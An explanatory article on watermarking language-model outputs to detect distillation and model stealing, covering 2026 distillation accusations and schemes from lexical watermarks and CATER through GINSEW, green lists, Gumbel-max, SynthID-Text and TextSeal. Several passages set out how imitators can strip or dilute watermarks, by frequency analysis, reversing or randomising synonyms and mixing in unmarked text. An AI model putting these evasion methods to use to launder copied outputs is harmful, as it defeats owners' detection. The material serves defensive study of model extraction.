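# Watermarking as a defence against distillation and model stealing in language generation models

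## What distillation is and what a watermark can reveal about it

Distillation trains one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A customer who collects enough answers from a company's strong model can use them to build a competing product. A watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers do not notice but that someone with a secret number, the key, can detect. A student trained on watermarked text tends to pick up the pattern, so the teacher's owner can check a competitor's model for it.

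### How a student learns from a teacher's text

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary of many thousands. After "The soup was too", it might give "salty" 0.40, "hot" 0.35 and "thin" 0.10, and spread the remaining 0.15 over all the other tokens. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's probability for the next token given all the earlier ones is written p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

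The next token is less certain at some generation steps than at others. After "The capital of France is", for example, nearly all the probability is on "Paris". This uncertainty is called entropy. A watermark works by influencing which token is drawn, so it has no effect where only one token is plausible.

To train a student, a developer takes a passage that the teacher generated and, at every position, looks up the probability q that the student gave to the teacher's token. The penalty is −log q, which is large when q is small. The training program adjusts the student's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over a great many passages. If the teacher continues with "salty" 40 per cent of the time in some context, a student that assigns it 0.40 has a lower average penalty than one that assigns 0.30 or 0.50. The average penalty equals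 the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between the two models' probabilities and reaches zero only when they match.

The developer doesn't need to see the teacher's weights, because the text is a large sample from the teacher's probabilities and is enough to estimate them. The student can be smaller than the teacher or have a quite different internal design. Abilities transfer because they show up in the text. For example, a worked solution to a mathematics problem is a sequence of tokens, and a student that predicts each of them well has partly learned to solve such problems. This is also why developers value reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer.

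"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, traces it to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution at each step. Outside customers cannot train a student this way because companies' interfaces do not disclose the necessary probabilities. A student trained only on text gets the teacher's choice at each step but not the probabilities behind it, and needs more text to recover them. Lambert cautions that researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse. He also notes that the strongest models now go through large-scale reinforcement learning as well, in which a model is rewarded for its own good attempts, and that another model's text cannot replace those attempts.

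### Ordinary practice and breach of terms

Most developers use distillation. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), calls it widely used and legitimate, and notes that leading laboratories distil their own large models into cheaper ones for customers. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, accused a Chinese company of theft by distillation. The same week, he said that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Companies also train on text from other companies' models, and this happens in both directions between the United States and China. The American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, as Fortune reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes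 Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026).

When distillation is a breach, it is usually a breach of contract. For years, providers' terms of service have forbidden customers to use outputs to build competing models. According to Interconnects, academics and builders of open models in the United States used to worry about these clauses, but the worry faded during 2024, and no provider had acted against a small developer. Other clauses restrict who may have access. Anthropic, for example, does not sell its model Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. A developer can therefore break the rules by opening accounts under false names, by training a competing model on the outputs, or both. Model stealing, or model extraction, means copying a model's abilities by querying it without permission, and distillation is the usual way to do this to a language model.

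The law is less definite than the contracts. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law defines distillation clearly enough to act on (*AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds*, 2026). American industry is also divided. In July 2026, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a joint letter asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with the unauthorised taking of data. A watermark can at best show that a student learned from the teacher's text, not whether the developer had permission, which depends on the contract.

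### The accusations of 2026

The best-known figures for the scale of unauthorised distillation come from companies that say their models were targeted. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic stated that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts to hold nearly 29 million more exchanges between April and June.

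The number of exchanges is a crude measure of benefit. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the MiniMax and Moonshot traffic would come to 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on, held 20 billion. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were negligible for any model the company might release.

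The US government made a broader charge on 8 September 2026. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted "billions of tokens" over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, in violation of the American companies' terms of use. They also alleged that the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies recommended countermeasures, including subtly altering answers to suspected distillers.

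In the advisory, the agencies list the models they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which both came out after mid-2025. R1 had already been public since January 2025. Later revisions of V3 could have drawn on those two models, but only after the period the agencies give. This error does not refute the general charge, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

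The accused companies have said little. The fullest reply concerns Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the agencies say learned from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On 21 July, a day before the White House made its accusation, Huang Zhenxin, who runs Kimi's enterprise business, said that K3's gains came from original work on the model's architecture and not from distilling existing models, as 林 reported in *新模型爆火，月之暗面首次回应模型蒸馏、暂停新客订阅等质疑* (2026). He was responding to talk about K3 and did not address Anthropic's figures from February. After the accusation, another Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in fifteen days, a remark quoted in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026). The dates make it hard to believe that Fable's text was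 the foundation of K3, but they don't rule out a late round of training on a smaller amount of it.

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press when the September advisory appeared, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's Ministry of Commerce said in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) that the allegations had no basis in fact or law. It also called distillation a neutral and common practice, accused American companies of distilling Chinese models extensively, and described the geographic restrictions in American user agreements as unfair terms. The statement gives little help in establishing what happened because it both denies the conduct and defends it.

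Anthropic traced the accounts through internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It watched MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release, and it checked the timing of that campaign against MiniMax's public product plans. This is good evidence about who asked the questions, but much weaker evidence about what the developers did with the answers. A watermark could provide better evidence of how the answers were used.

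In July 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in a television interview that many Chinese models carried the watermarks of American language models, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報, in *AI丨美將調查華涉蒸餾美模型*. As reported, he didn't name a watermark or give a test or an error rate, and he may have meant something looser. In January 2026, for instance, users noticed that Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* treats this as a sign of training on Anthropic's data. That may well be right, but a model can also pick up the name from the many conversations with Claude on the public web, and nobody knows how often models that weren't distilled from Claude make the same mistake. With a deliberate watermark, the owner can calculate how often such models would test positive by chance.

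### Marking the outputs and testing the suspect

Suppose that the teacher's owner has a key that divides the vocabulary, afresh at each step, into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. In ordinary text about 50 per cent of tokens fall in the favoured half by chance. The owner tilts the teacher's draws so that 60 per cent do. Without the key the division looks random, and readers see normal prose. The owner goes on selling access and waits. A year later a competitor releases a model, which now becomes the suspect. The owner puts questions to it, collects 10,000 tokens of answers and counts the favoured ones with the key. A model with no link to the key should produce about 5,000. The suspect produces 5,150. (These numbers are invented, and real watermarks differ in how they use the key, but the procedure is the general one.)

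For a model with no link to the key, the count behaves like the number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, with an average of 5,000 and a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. The suspect's count of 5,150 is three standard deviations above that average. An unconnected model would score at least that high with a probability of about 0.0014, which is the p-value. This is not the probability that the suspect did not copy, which also depends on how likely copying was before the test.

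An owner who wants to test many models needs a rule fixed in advance, such as flagging any model that produces 5,117 or more favoured tokens. The false positive rate is the share of innocent models that the test flags. Under this rule it is about 1 per cent, so an owner who tests a hundred innocent models should expect to accuse about one of them. The detection rate is the share of models trained on marked text that the test flags. If training leaves such models with 51.5 per cent favoured tokens, their counts scatter around 5,150 and about three in four reach the threshold, which makes the detection rate about 75 per cent.

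Increasing the text to 40,000 tokens from each suspect raises the detection rate for the same faint trace above 99.9 per cent, with the threshold adjusted to keep the false positive rate at 1 per cent. All of this assumes that each token is a separate piece of evidence. If a suspect repeats one phrase ten times and the owner counts every repetition as new evidence, the p-values will be far too small.

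### A marked text and a marked model

A watermark key can help to establish whether the teacher model generated a given text, or whether another model was trained on the teacher's text. People often confuse these two questions. A school that wants to know if a pupil's essay came from a chatbot is asking the first. A company that suspects a competitor of distilling its model is asking the second, and it has to examine text generated by the competitor's model. That text carries the watermark only to the extent that training on the teacher's text changed which words the competitor's model tends to choose.

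A watermark is much harder to detect in the student's text than in the teacher's. With the same invented figures, a 400-token essay by the teacher has about 240 favoured tokens where chance would give 200. The standard deviation is 10, so the excess is four standard deviations, which is enough to detect the watermark. If 51.5 per cent of the student's tokens are favoured, the owner needs nearly 18,000 tokens to reach the same four standard deviations. A watermark that works well for essays may therefore be of little use against distillation. Researchers call a watermark radioactive if it leaves a detectable trace in models trained on the marked text, and a designer has to establish this property separately.

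The two questions can also have different answers for the same suspect. A service that secretly passes its customers' questions on to the teacher will return fully marked text without any training. Marked files on a competitor's disk show that someone obtained the teacher's text, but not that a model learned from it. A trace in a model also doesn't show how the developer got the text, which may have come from public web pages where the teacher's customers had posted it.

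This kind of test would probably miss distillation that uses the teacher only to grade answers. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student trained on these grades is never trained on Claude's sentences, so it can't pick up a pattern in them. Anthropic also describes prompts that asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. These produce long passages of Claude's own prose, which are much better suited to carrying a watermark.

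### What the owner can inspect and what the owner knows

How hard it is to test a suspect model depends mostly on whether the owner can get its weights or only its answers, and on whether the owner knows which texts it was trained on.

In an open-weight test, the owner has the suspect model's weights, so they can run it privately on any preceding text and read the probability it gives to every token at every step. For example, they can see that the suspect gave "salty" a probability of 0.43 and "hot" 0.33, whereas an answer would show only that it wrote "salty". The owner therefore doesn't have to average out the randomness of sampling. In a black-box test, the owner has only the text obtained by querying the suspect, which depends on that randomness and on any instructions and filters the competitor has placed around the model.

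Knowing the training texts helps the owner because the key favours different tokens in different contexts. A student that has learned to prefer "salty" after "The soup was too" has learned nothing about which tokens the key favours after "The train was". The trace is strongest in contexts from the training texts, so an owner who knows the texts can test those contexts. Otherwise, the owner has to try many contexts, most of which weaken the result.

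| | Owner knows the training texts | Owner does not know them |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights available** | Run the suspect on those same texts and read its probabilities for each next token | Run it on other text and look for a preference for favoured tokens wherever contexts happen to overlap |
| **Only answers available** | Ask the questions, or give the openings, that produced those texts and score the answers | Ask about many subjects, collect a large amount of text and score all of it |

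Test conditions are easiest in the upper left of the table and hardest in the lower right, and real cases tend to fall in between. A provider can keep a record of every answer it sold, but it does not know which of them a competitor kept. Distillers' methods of access make the record harder to use. Anthropic found a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. NSA, CISA and FBI also describe intermediaries that automatically obscure who is asking. The student may have been trained on, say, a tenth of the answers on record.

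Testers are currently better placed on access to weights, because several of the accused companies publish theirs. Huang told 林 that Moonshot had released its models openly since Kimi K2 and would continue to do so. Anyone with enough hardware can run such a model and examine its predictions, though the hardware for K3's 2.8 trillion parameters is expensive. A competitor that expects a test can also withhold its next model's weights.

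## The first watermarks for translation and text-generation services

*Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues, 2011) describes one of the earliest text watermarks, which Google researchers built to recognise their translation system's output and keep it out of the system's training data. Such systems learn from web pages that exist in two languages, and by 2011 many of those pages were machine translations. The team searched the pages it had collected for the code of translation plug-ins and found that plug-ins had produced 50.6 per cent of the Tagalog–English material and 44.5 per cent of the Hindi–English.

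A translation system can usually offer many acceptable versions of a sentence. The watermarked system produced 100 candidates, and a secret hash function turned each candidate into a string of ones and zeros that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The system then returned a candidate with an unusually large share of ones, after penalising those it rated as poorer translations. The owner can test a document from its text alone, by hashing its sentences and counting the ones. Text from any other source should give ones about half the time, so the p-value comes from the same coin-tossing calculation as before.

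The team measured the loss of translation quality in BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a translation matches a human one. With a watermark that lowered the score by 0.2, the test recognised 85 per cent of the marked French text and over 90 per cent of the Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. Changing one word gives a sentence an entirely new hash, so the team also tried hashing every run of three to five words, which limits the effect of an edit to the runs around it. Recognition of French fell to 77 per cent. Hashing single words would have limited the effect of edits further, but a few common words make up so much of any text that the bits no longer behave like independent coin tosses, and the test wrongly identified far too many unmarked documents as marked.

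The 2011 team had no reason to train a student model. Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) showed in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* that commercial translation services could be copied. They sent English sentences to a service, trained their own model on the German translations it returned, and used the copy to find inputs that the real services mistranslated. Their defence was to return alternative translations that push the copy's training in the wrong direction, at some loss of translation quality and speed.

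### Replacing words with synonyms

*Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a watermark designed specifically to catch imitators. The service edits each answer just before sending it. The owner lists frequent adjectives, looks up rarer synonyms for each, and uses a secret hash to choose one word from every group. The service then always replaces "great" with "outstanding", for example. A variant fixes the British or American spelling of each word instead.

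The owner runs a black-box test on a suspect model by sending it queries and counting words in the answers. If n words come from the synonym groups and k of them are the chosen ones, the hit ratio is k/n. With M substitutes for each word, the team assumes an innocent model hits the chosen word with probability 1/(M + 1). The binomial distribution then gives the p-value. For M = 2, a student translation model had a hit ratio of 0.92, compared with about 0.33 expected by chance, and the p-value was below 10⁻⁸ on only 200 test sentences. The student's BLEU fell from 30.3 to 30.1.

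The p-value assumes an expected share of 1/(M + 1). Writers don't use "great" and "outstanding" equally often, so this share holds only if the hash balances common and rare words across all the groups. The team reports that unmarked models came close to this share, but an owner with a short word list could get an unbalanced split by chance.

The same experiments were the first to test the 2011 watermark against distillation. When the hash covered single words, 65 per cent of the student's translations contained more ones than zeros, with a p-value below 10⁻⁴. When it covered three-word runs or whole sentences, the figure was 54 per cent, which is not statistically significant. A student can learn to prefer a word, but it can't learn a preference from the hashes of whole sentences because they have no regularity that carries over to new sentences. The single-word version, which survived distillation,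 was also the one with an unacceptable false positive rate in 2011.

Synonym replacement is easy to explain to a court, which its designers count as an advantage, but the replacements are also easy to notice. Output from the designers' own student models included the phrase "there can be a outstanding deal of individual variability" and described a gap in investment returns as "historically eminent".

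### Word choice that depends on grammar

An imitator can find the replaced words without reading the answers, by counting how often each word appears. If ordinary English contains "great" many times for every "outstanding", and a service's answers contain "outstanding" but never "great", both words stand out. He, Xu and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this against their own earlier scheme in *CATER*. They compared marked text with five million ordinary web sentences and looked at the hundred most common words in each. The replaced words and their substitutes showed the largest changes in frequency. An imitator could reverse the substitutions before training, and could defeat the spelling variant by converting everything to one spelling.

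CATER ties each replacement to a grammatical condition. For example, the service might write "area" after a pronoun and "region" after a word such as "the". Each word is then about as common overall as before, and only the pairing with its context changes. To choose the rules, the owner minimises

D( Σ_c P̂(w|c)P(c), Σ_c P(w|c)P(c) ) − (α/|C|) Σ_c D( P̂(w|c), P(w|c) ).

Here P(w|c) is the normal probability of word w under condition c, P̂(w|c) is its probability under the watermark, C is the set of conditions and D is a squared distance. The first term is the change in each word's overall frequency, which should be small, and the second is the change within each condition, which should be large so that the owner can detect it. From fifty pairs of synonyms, the team kept the ten that changed overall frequencies least.

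The test again needs only the suspect's text. The owner counts how often the suspect's choices follow the rules and compares this with the rate in the teacher's training data, which is a better baseline than an assumed even split. The test gave p-values below 10⁻⁷ for students of the marked models in both translation and news summarisation. The earlier synonym scheme gave 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸ on the same tasks. Watermarking lowered translation quality by 0.3 BLEU.

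Longer conditions hide the rules better. With 36 grammatical tags, a rule that looks at one neighbouring word has 36 possible conditions, and a rule that looks at three has 46,656. Most of these turn up so rarely in the imitator's sample that, by chance, only one of the two synonyms appears with them, and the imitator cannot tell these accidents from real rules. But longer conditions also weaken the mark in the student. The p-value bound rose from 10⁻⁷ with one neighbour to 10⁻³ with three, while unmarked students sometimes gave values not far above 10⁻². The team warned that providers could use such a narrow gap to sue innocent services, and suggested that judges require a p-value below 10⁻⁶, which the three-neighbour version would not meet.

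CATER was also easier to dilute than the lexical watermark, which remained detectable when only about 10 per cent of the student's training data carried it. CATER was detectable only when more than half of the data was watermarked. Ordinary text uses both synonyms in every condition, so adding it to the training data quickly obscures the pattern. An imitator who suspects a synonym watermark can also disrupt all its rules without knowing them, by replacing synonyms at random. The CATER paper predicted that such wholesale replacement would ruin the copied model, but in later tests it lowered quality by about one BLEU point.

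### A wave in a classifier's probabilities

The next step was to alter the probabilities from which a model chooses, instead of editing its finished text. The idea came from image classification. In *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, Charette, Chu and colleagues (2022) studied imitators who average the outputs of several teachers. Averaging can erase a watermark made of a few deliberately wrong answers. Their watermark is instead a cosine wave in the probabilities, and averaging lowers the wave's height but doesn't change its frequency.

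Zhao, Li and Wang (2022), in *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP*, adapted the wave to language. Their teachers were versions of BERT, a model with 110 million parameters, for four tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, recognising paraphrases, tagging parts of speech and finding names. These models choose a label from a short list and do not write text. The service uses one token of the input x and some secret random numbers to compute a value g(x) between 0 and 1. It then changes the probability p of one secretly chosen label to

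ŷ = [p + ε(1 + cos(f·g(x)))] / (1 + 2ε),

where f is a secret frequency and ε sets the strength. The other labels share the opposite wave, so the total remains 1. If customers receive only a label, the service draws it at random from the altered probabilities, and the wave persists in how often each label appears.

The owner looks for the wave by reading the suspect's probabilities for many inputs and measuring how far the secret frequency stands out from the others. The team trained ten students on marked outputs and compared them with twenty innocent models. Ten of the innocent models were a particularly good control because they had copied an unmarked version of the same teacher, so they resembled the teacher in everything except the watermark. In all four tasks, every marked student scored above 16 and every innocent model below 5. DeepJudge, an earlier method that compares the two models'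 outputs directly, could not separate the groups in either tagging task.

Accuracy in the sentiment task fell from 92.8 to 88.4 per cent when the service drew its labels at random from its predicted probabilities, and the other tasks lost 1.2 points or less. Much of this loss comes from the random draw rather than the wave, because a classifier that gives an answer a probability of 70 per cent will return a different one 30 per cent of the time. The team limited the loss by watermarking only half the inputs. If the service returns full probabilities instead, an imitator can remove most of the wave by keeping only the top label for each input.

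### GINSEW: a wave across the vocabulary

A model that writes text chooses among thousands of tokens at each step, so marking a single one would leave hardly any signal. Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, divided the vocabulary at random into two equal groups and applied the wave to the groups' total probabilities. They named the method GINSEW. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the totals for the two groups at some step. The service changes them to

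Q̃₁ = [Q₁ + ε(1 + cos(f·g(x)))] / (1 + 2ε)

Q̃₂ = [Q₂ + ε(1 − cos(f·g(x)))] / (1 + 2ε).

The new totals still add up to 1. The service then multiplies the probability of every token in the first group by Q̃₁/Q₁ and of every token in the second by Q̃₂/Q₂, so tokens within a group keep their relative probabilities.

The value g(x) depends on the second token of the input. The key contains a row of random numbers for every token in the vocabulary, plus one more random vector, v. The service multiplies each number in the second token's row by the matching number in v and adds up the products. These sums follow a bell curve, and a standard transformation spreads them evenly between 0 and 1 to give g(x). In translation, the input is the German sentence, so g(x) stays the same throughout the English output and changes from one sentence to the next. With the team's frequency of f = 16, the cosine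 goes through about two and a half cycles as g(x) runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that the first group has a total probability of 0.60 at some step. At the team's usual strength, ε = 0.2, the wave raises this to (0.60 + 0.40)/1.4 = 0.71 at its crest and lowers it to 0.60/1.4 = 0.43 at its trough. This large change rarely shows in the output because the team's models used beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and returns one with a high overall probability. The wave mostly affects choices between wordings that are almost equally probable. In the published examples, "first of all" becomes "first" and "is not" becomes "isn't".

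### Finding the wave in a student

A student that learns from these sentences also learns to favour the first group for some inputs and the second group for others, in step with g(x). To find the pattern, the owner

1. gives the suspect a set of inputs, ideally ones that the suspected imitator once sent to the service, and computes g(x) for each;
2. reads the suspect's probabilities at every step of its answer and adds up those of the first group;
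3. plots each total against g(x), leaving out totals below a cutoff (0.6 in the team's worked example); and
4. measures how well waves of different frequencies fit the points.

The last step uses a Lomb–Scargle periodogram, a method from astronomy for finding periodic signals in unevenly spaced observations. For each trial frequency, it fits the best combination of a cosine and a sine to the points. The power at that frequency reflects how much the fit reduces the squared error. The final score is the average power in a narrow band around the secret frequency divided by the average power at all other frequencies. A model that was not trained on the watermarked outputs should not show a peak at the secret frequency.

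In the team's example, a student scored above 20 and an innocent model close to 0. The team treated scores above 5 as positive, a threshold it chose by experiment rather than from a calculated false positive rate. Someone with the wrong key would compute the wrong g(x) for every input, which scrambles the points horizontally and hides the peak.

This is an open-weight test, and the team imagines an arbitrator, such as a law enforcement agency, with full access to both models. When only text is available, the owner can record a 1 for each token from the first group and a 0 for each token from the second, then run the same periodogram. One student model scored 8.35 this way, compared with 18.3 for the probability-based test in the default setting. Both versions require the owner to know the input behind every answer, because g(x) can't be computed without it.

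### How GINSEW compared with earlier schemes

The team tested GINSEW on two German–English translation collections, IWSLT14 and WMT14, and on ROCStories, where a model reads four sentences of a story and writes the fifth. For each scheme and task, they trained 20 students on marked output and 30 innocent models on the original data, then ranked all 50 by test score. They summarised each ranking by its mean average precision, which is calculated by finding the share of students among the models from the top of the list down to and including each student, then averaging these shares. A mean average precision of 100 means that every student ranked above every innocent model, while a random order would give a little over 40.

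| Mean average precision | IWSLT14 | WMT14 | ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical watermark | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CATER | 76.4 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| GINSEW | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lexical watermark, synonyms randomised | 63.1 | 62.3 | 59.6 |
| CATER, synonyms randomised | 68.5 | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| GINSEW, synonyms randomised | 87.7 | 86.9 | 93.2 |

GINSEW's advertised gain of 19 to 29 points was measured against CATER, the better of the two earlier schemes, after an attack that replaced words in the suspect model's output with random synonyms. Without the attack, GINSEW and the lexical watermark both separated the models perfectly. The comparison also favours GINSEW because its main test uses the suspect model's probabilities, while the other two schemes use only text.

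The watermark reduced quality only slightly. BLEU fell from 34.6 to 34.2 on IWSLT14 and from 30.8 to 30.6 on WMT14. On ROCStories, ROUGE-L, a similar measure of overlap with a reference text, fell from 16.5 to 16.1. The earlier schemes lowered the scores slightly more in each case. Lowering ε below 0.1 would have preserved more quality, but the peak was hard to find at those values.

Zhao and colleagues' results partly contradict their claim that a student can avoid the signature only by learning badly. Detection was perfect for students with four or six layers in each half of the network. With two layers, the detection score on IWSLT14 dropped to 64.4, although these students' translations were only one BLEU point worse. The team suggests that small models lack the capacity to learn the hidden signal.

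### From single-task models to general ones

*ModelShield* (Pang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) later applied GINSEW's wave to InternLM-22B, a general-purpose language model. The watermark still transferred to the student (p ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷), but the teacher's writing became much worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, was 298, compared with 3 to 8 for the other watermarks tested. Pang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, in which the teacher is instructed to insert unusual words that it chooses itself, so they had no incentive to tune GINSEW carefully.

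The formula nevertheless suggests why the damage could be so severe. When only one token is plausible, its group has a probability close to 1. At the wave's trough, with ε = 0.2, this falls to 1/1.4 = 0.71, and the other 29 per cent goes to wrong tokens. Beam search hides the problem because the right token is still the most probable. A general model usually samples its tokens at random, so it would pick a wrong one at more than a quarter of such steps. Green-list watermarks, which other researchers introduced at about the same time as GINSEW, avoid this because they raise a favoured token's probability only in proportion to what it already was.

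Other features of the early schemes also suit a single task better than a chat service. A chat model often receives the same hidden instructions before every question. If the service computed g(x) from the second token of the whole input, g(x) would never change and there would be no wave to find. The owner would have to use a token from the customer's question instead, and would need to know that question when testing the suspect model.

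The students were also unusual because, in the main experiments, they learned their one task entirely from the teacher's marked output. Some evidence suggests that the marks also reach models already trained on other text. The lexical watermark gave p-values below 10⁻⁹ in students built on the pre-trained models mBART and BART, and Pang and colleagues detected it in students of GPT-3.5 that had been trained on just 4,000 marked answers. But the developer of a general model may combine one teacher's answers with far more material from other sources, and CATER and GINSEW both needed about half of a single task's training data to be marked.

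The tests on innocent models are the weakest part of the evidence. GINSEW's 30 innocent models were trained on human translations and stories, and none scored above the threshold. With so few models, a false positive rate of nearly 10 per cent could still produce that result. A general model released today has probably been trained on a lot of machine-written text from the web, possibly including the teacher's, and the early experiments included no innocent model of that kind.

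## Choosing and setting a watermark for a large language model

Watermarks for general-purpose models influence each token the model draws. Just before each draw, the program puts the key and the last few tokens (the window) through a pseudorandom function and uses the results to influence the draw. This function works like the secret hashes in the earlier schemes. The owner can later recompute the results from the text alone, whereas GINSEW also required the question behind every answer.

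### The green list

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced the green list in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step, the pseudorandom function puts a fixed fraction of the vocabulary, γ, on a list of favoured tokens. The watermark then adds a constant, δ, to the raw score (the logit) of every token on the list, just before the program converts scores into probabilities. A green token that had probability p ends up with

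p·e^δ / (G·e^δ + 1 − G),

where G is the total probability that the green tokens had before the change. A token off the list ends up with p divided by the same denominator.

In the earlier example, "The soup was too" gave "salty" a probability of 0.40 and "hot" 0.35. If "hot" is on the green list, "salty" is not, and the green tokens have a total probability of 0.40, then setting δ = 2 raises "hot" to 0.73 and lowers "salty" to 0.11. After a different window, "salty" might be on the list instead. The effect is small where one token is nearly certain. If the right token has a probability of 0.999 and is not on the list, the chance of a wrong one rises from 0.1 per cent to at most about 0.7 per cent.

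To test a text of T tokens, the owner rebuilds the list at every step and counts the green tokens, g. The z-score is the distance between this count and the count expected by chance, in standard deviations:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

If the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. If the owner counts 90, the z-score is 40/6.1, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would have a count that high.

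### Gumbel-max sampling

In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities alone and replaces only the source of randomness. The pseudorandom function gives every token a number R between 0 and 1. If p is the token's probability, the program writes the token with the largest value of

R^(1/p).

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the key gives them the numbers 0.5 and 0.8. Their values are 0.5^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.31 and 0.8^(1/0.4) ≈ 0.57, so the program picks the second token because its value is higher, although the first was more probable.

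Over many windows, the first token is still chosen 60 per cent of the time. The quantity −ln R is distributed like the waiting time for a bus that comes at random, once a minute on average. Dividing it by p gives the waiting time for a bus that comes p times a minute on average, and the token with the largest R^(1/p) is the one whose bus arrives first. If one line averages 0.6 buses a minute and another 0.4, the next bus comes from the 0.6 line 60 per cent of the time.

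A watermark with this property is distortion-free, meaning that each token's probability, averaged over all possible keys, is exactly what the model gave it. The green list changes these average probabilities. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and each has an even chance of being on the list, a δ of 2 raises the average probability of the rarer one to 0.023. If the rarer token is a wrong date, the error appears more than twice as often as it would without the watermark.

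For the Gumbel-max test, the owner looks up the number R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). Each unmarked token contributes 1 on average. The total for T unmarked tokens follows a gamma distribution, from which the owner can calculate an exact p-value. Marked tokens tend to have higher values of R and so contribute more, but only where the model had more than one possible token. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the expected total grows with the entropy of the text. A token with probability 1 contributes 1 on average whether the text is marked or not, while a marked choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 contributes about 1.49. Two hundred such choices would total about 298 on average instead of 200, an excess of about seven standard deviations.

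The main drawback is a loss of variety. Once the key is fixed, generation is not random, so the same question always gets the same answer, word for word. A model can also fall into a loop, because a repeated window produces the same numbers and often the same next token.

### SynthID-Text

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in *Nature* in 2024. At each step, the program draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and puts them through a knockout tournament. With three rounds, for example, it

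1. draws eight candidates, among which a likely token may appear several times;
2. uses the key and the window to give each token a 0 or a 1 for each round;
3. pairs the candidates and keeps the one with the higher number in each pair, choosing at random if they are equal; and
4. repeats this with the second and third rounds' numbers until one token remains, which it writes.

The program can calculate the result with a formula instead of drawing the candidates one by one. Let G be the total probability of the tokens that have a 1 in a given round. That round changes a token's probability from p to p(2 − G) if the token has a 1 and to p(1 − G) if it has a 0. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first rises to 0.84 when only it has a 1, falls to 0.36 when only the second has a 1, and stays at 0.6 when both have the same value. The average is 0.6, so a tournament of pairs is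 distortion-free. Matches between more than two candidates leave a stronger signal but change the average.

The owner tests a text by averaging the zeros and ones assigned to its tokens. Unmarked text should average one half. The same question can still get different answers because the candidates are random, though a fixed key makes those answers more similar.

Google also offers a detector that learns from examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text. Sander and colleagues did not use it in their comparisons because it has no controlled false positive rate and its results depend on the kind of text it learned from. An owner who plans to accuse a competitor needs a known error rate, so the simple average is safer.

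### TextSeal

TextSeal is a version of Gumbel-max that Meta's research laboratory FAIR published in May 2026. It uses two keys. At each step, TextSeal picks the second key with probability α, usually 0.1, and the first key otherwise, then chooses a token by the Gumbel-max rule. Because the key is picked at random, the same question can produce different answers.

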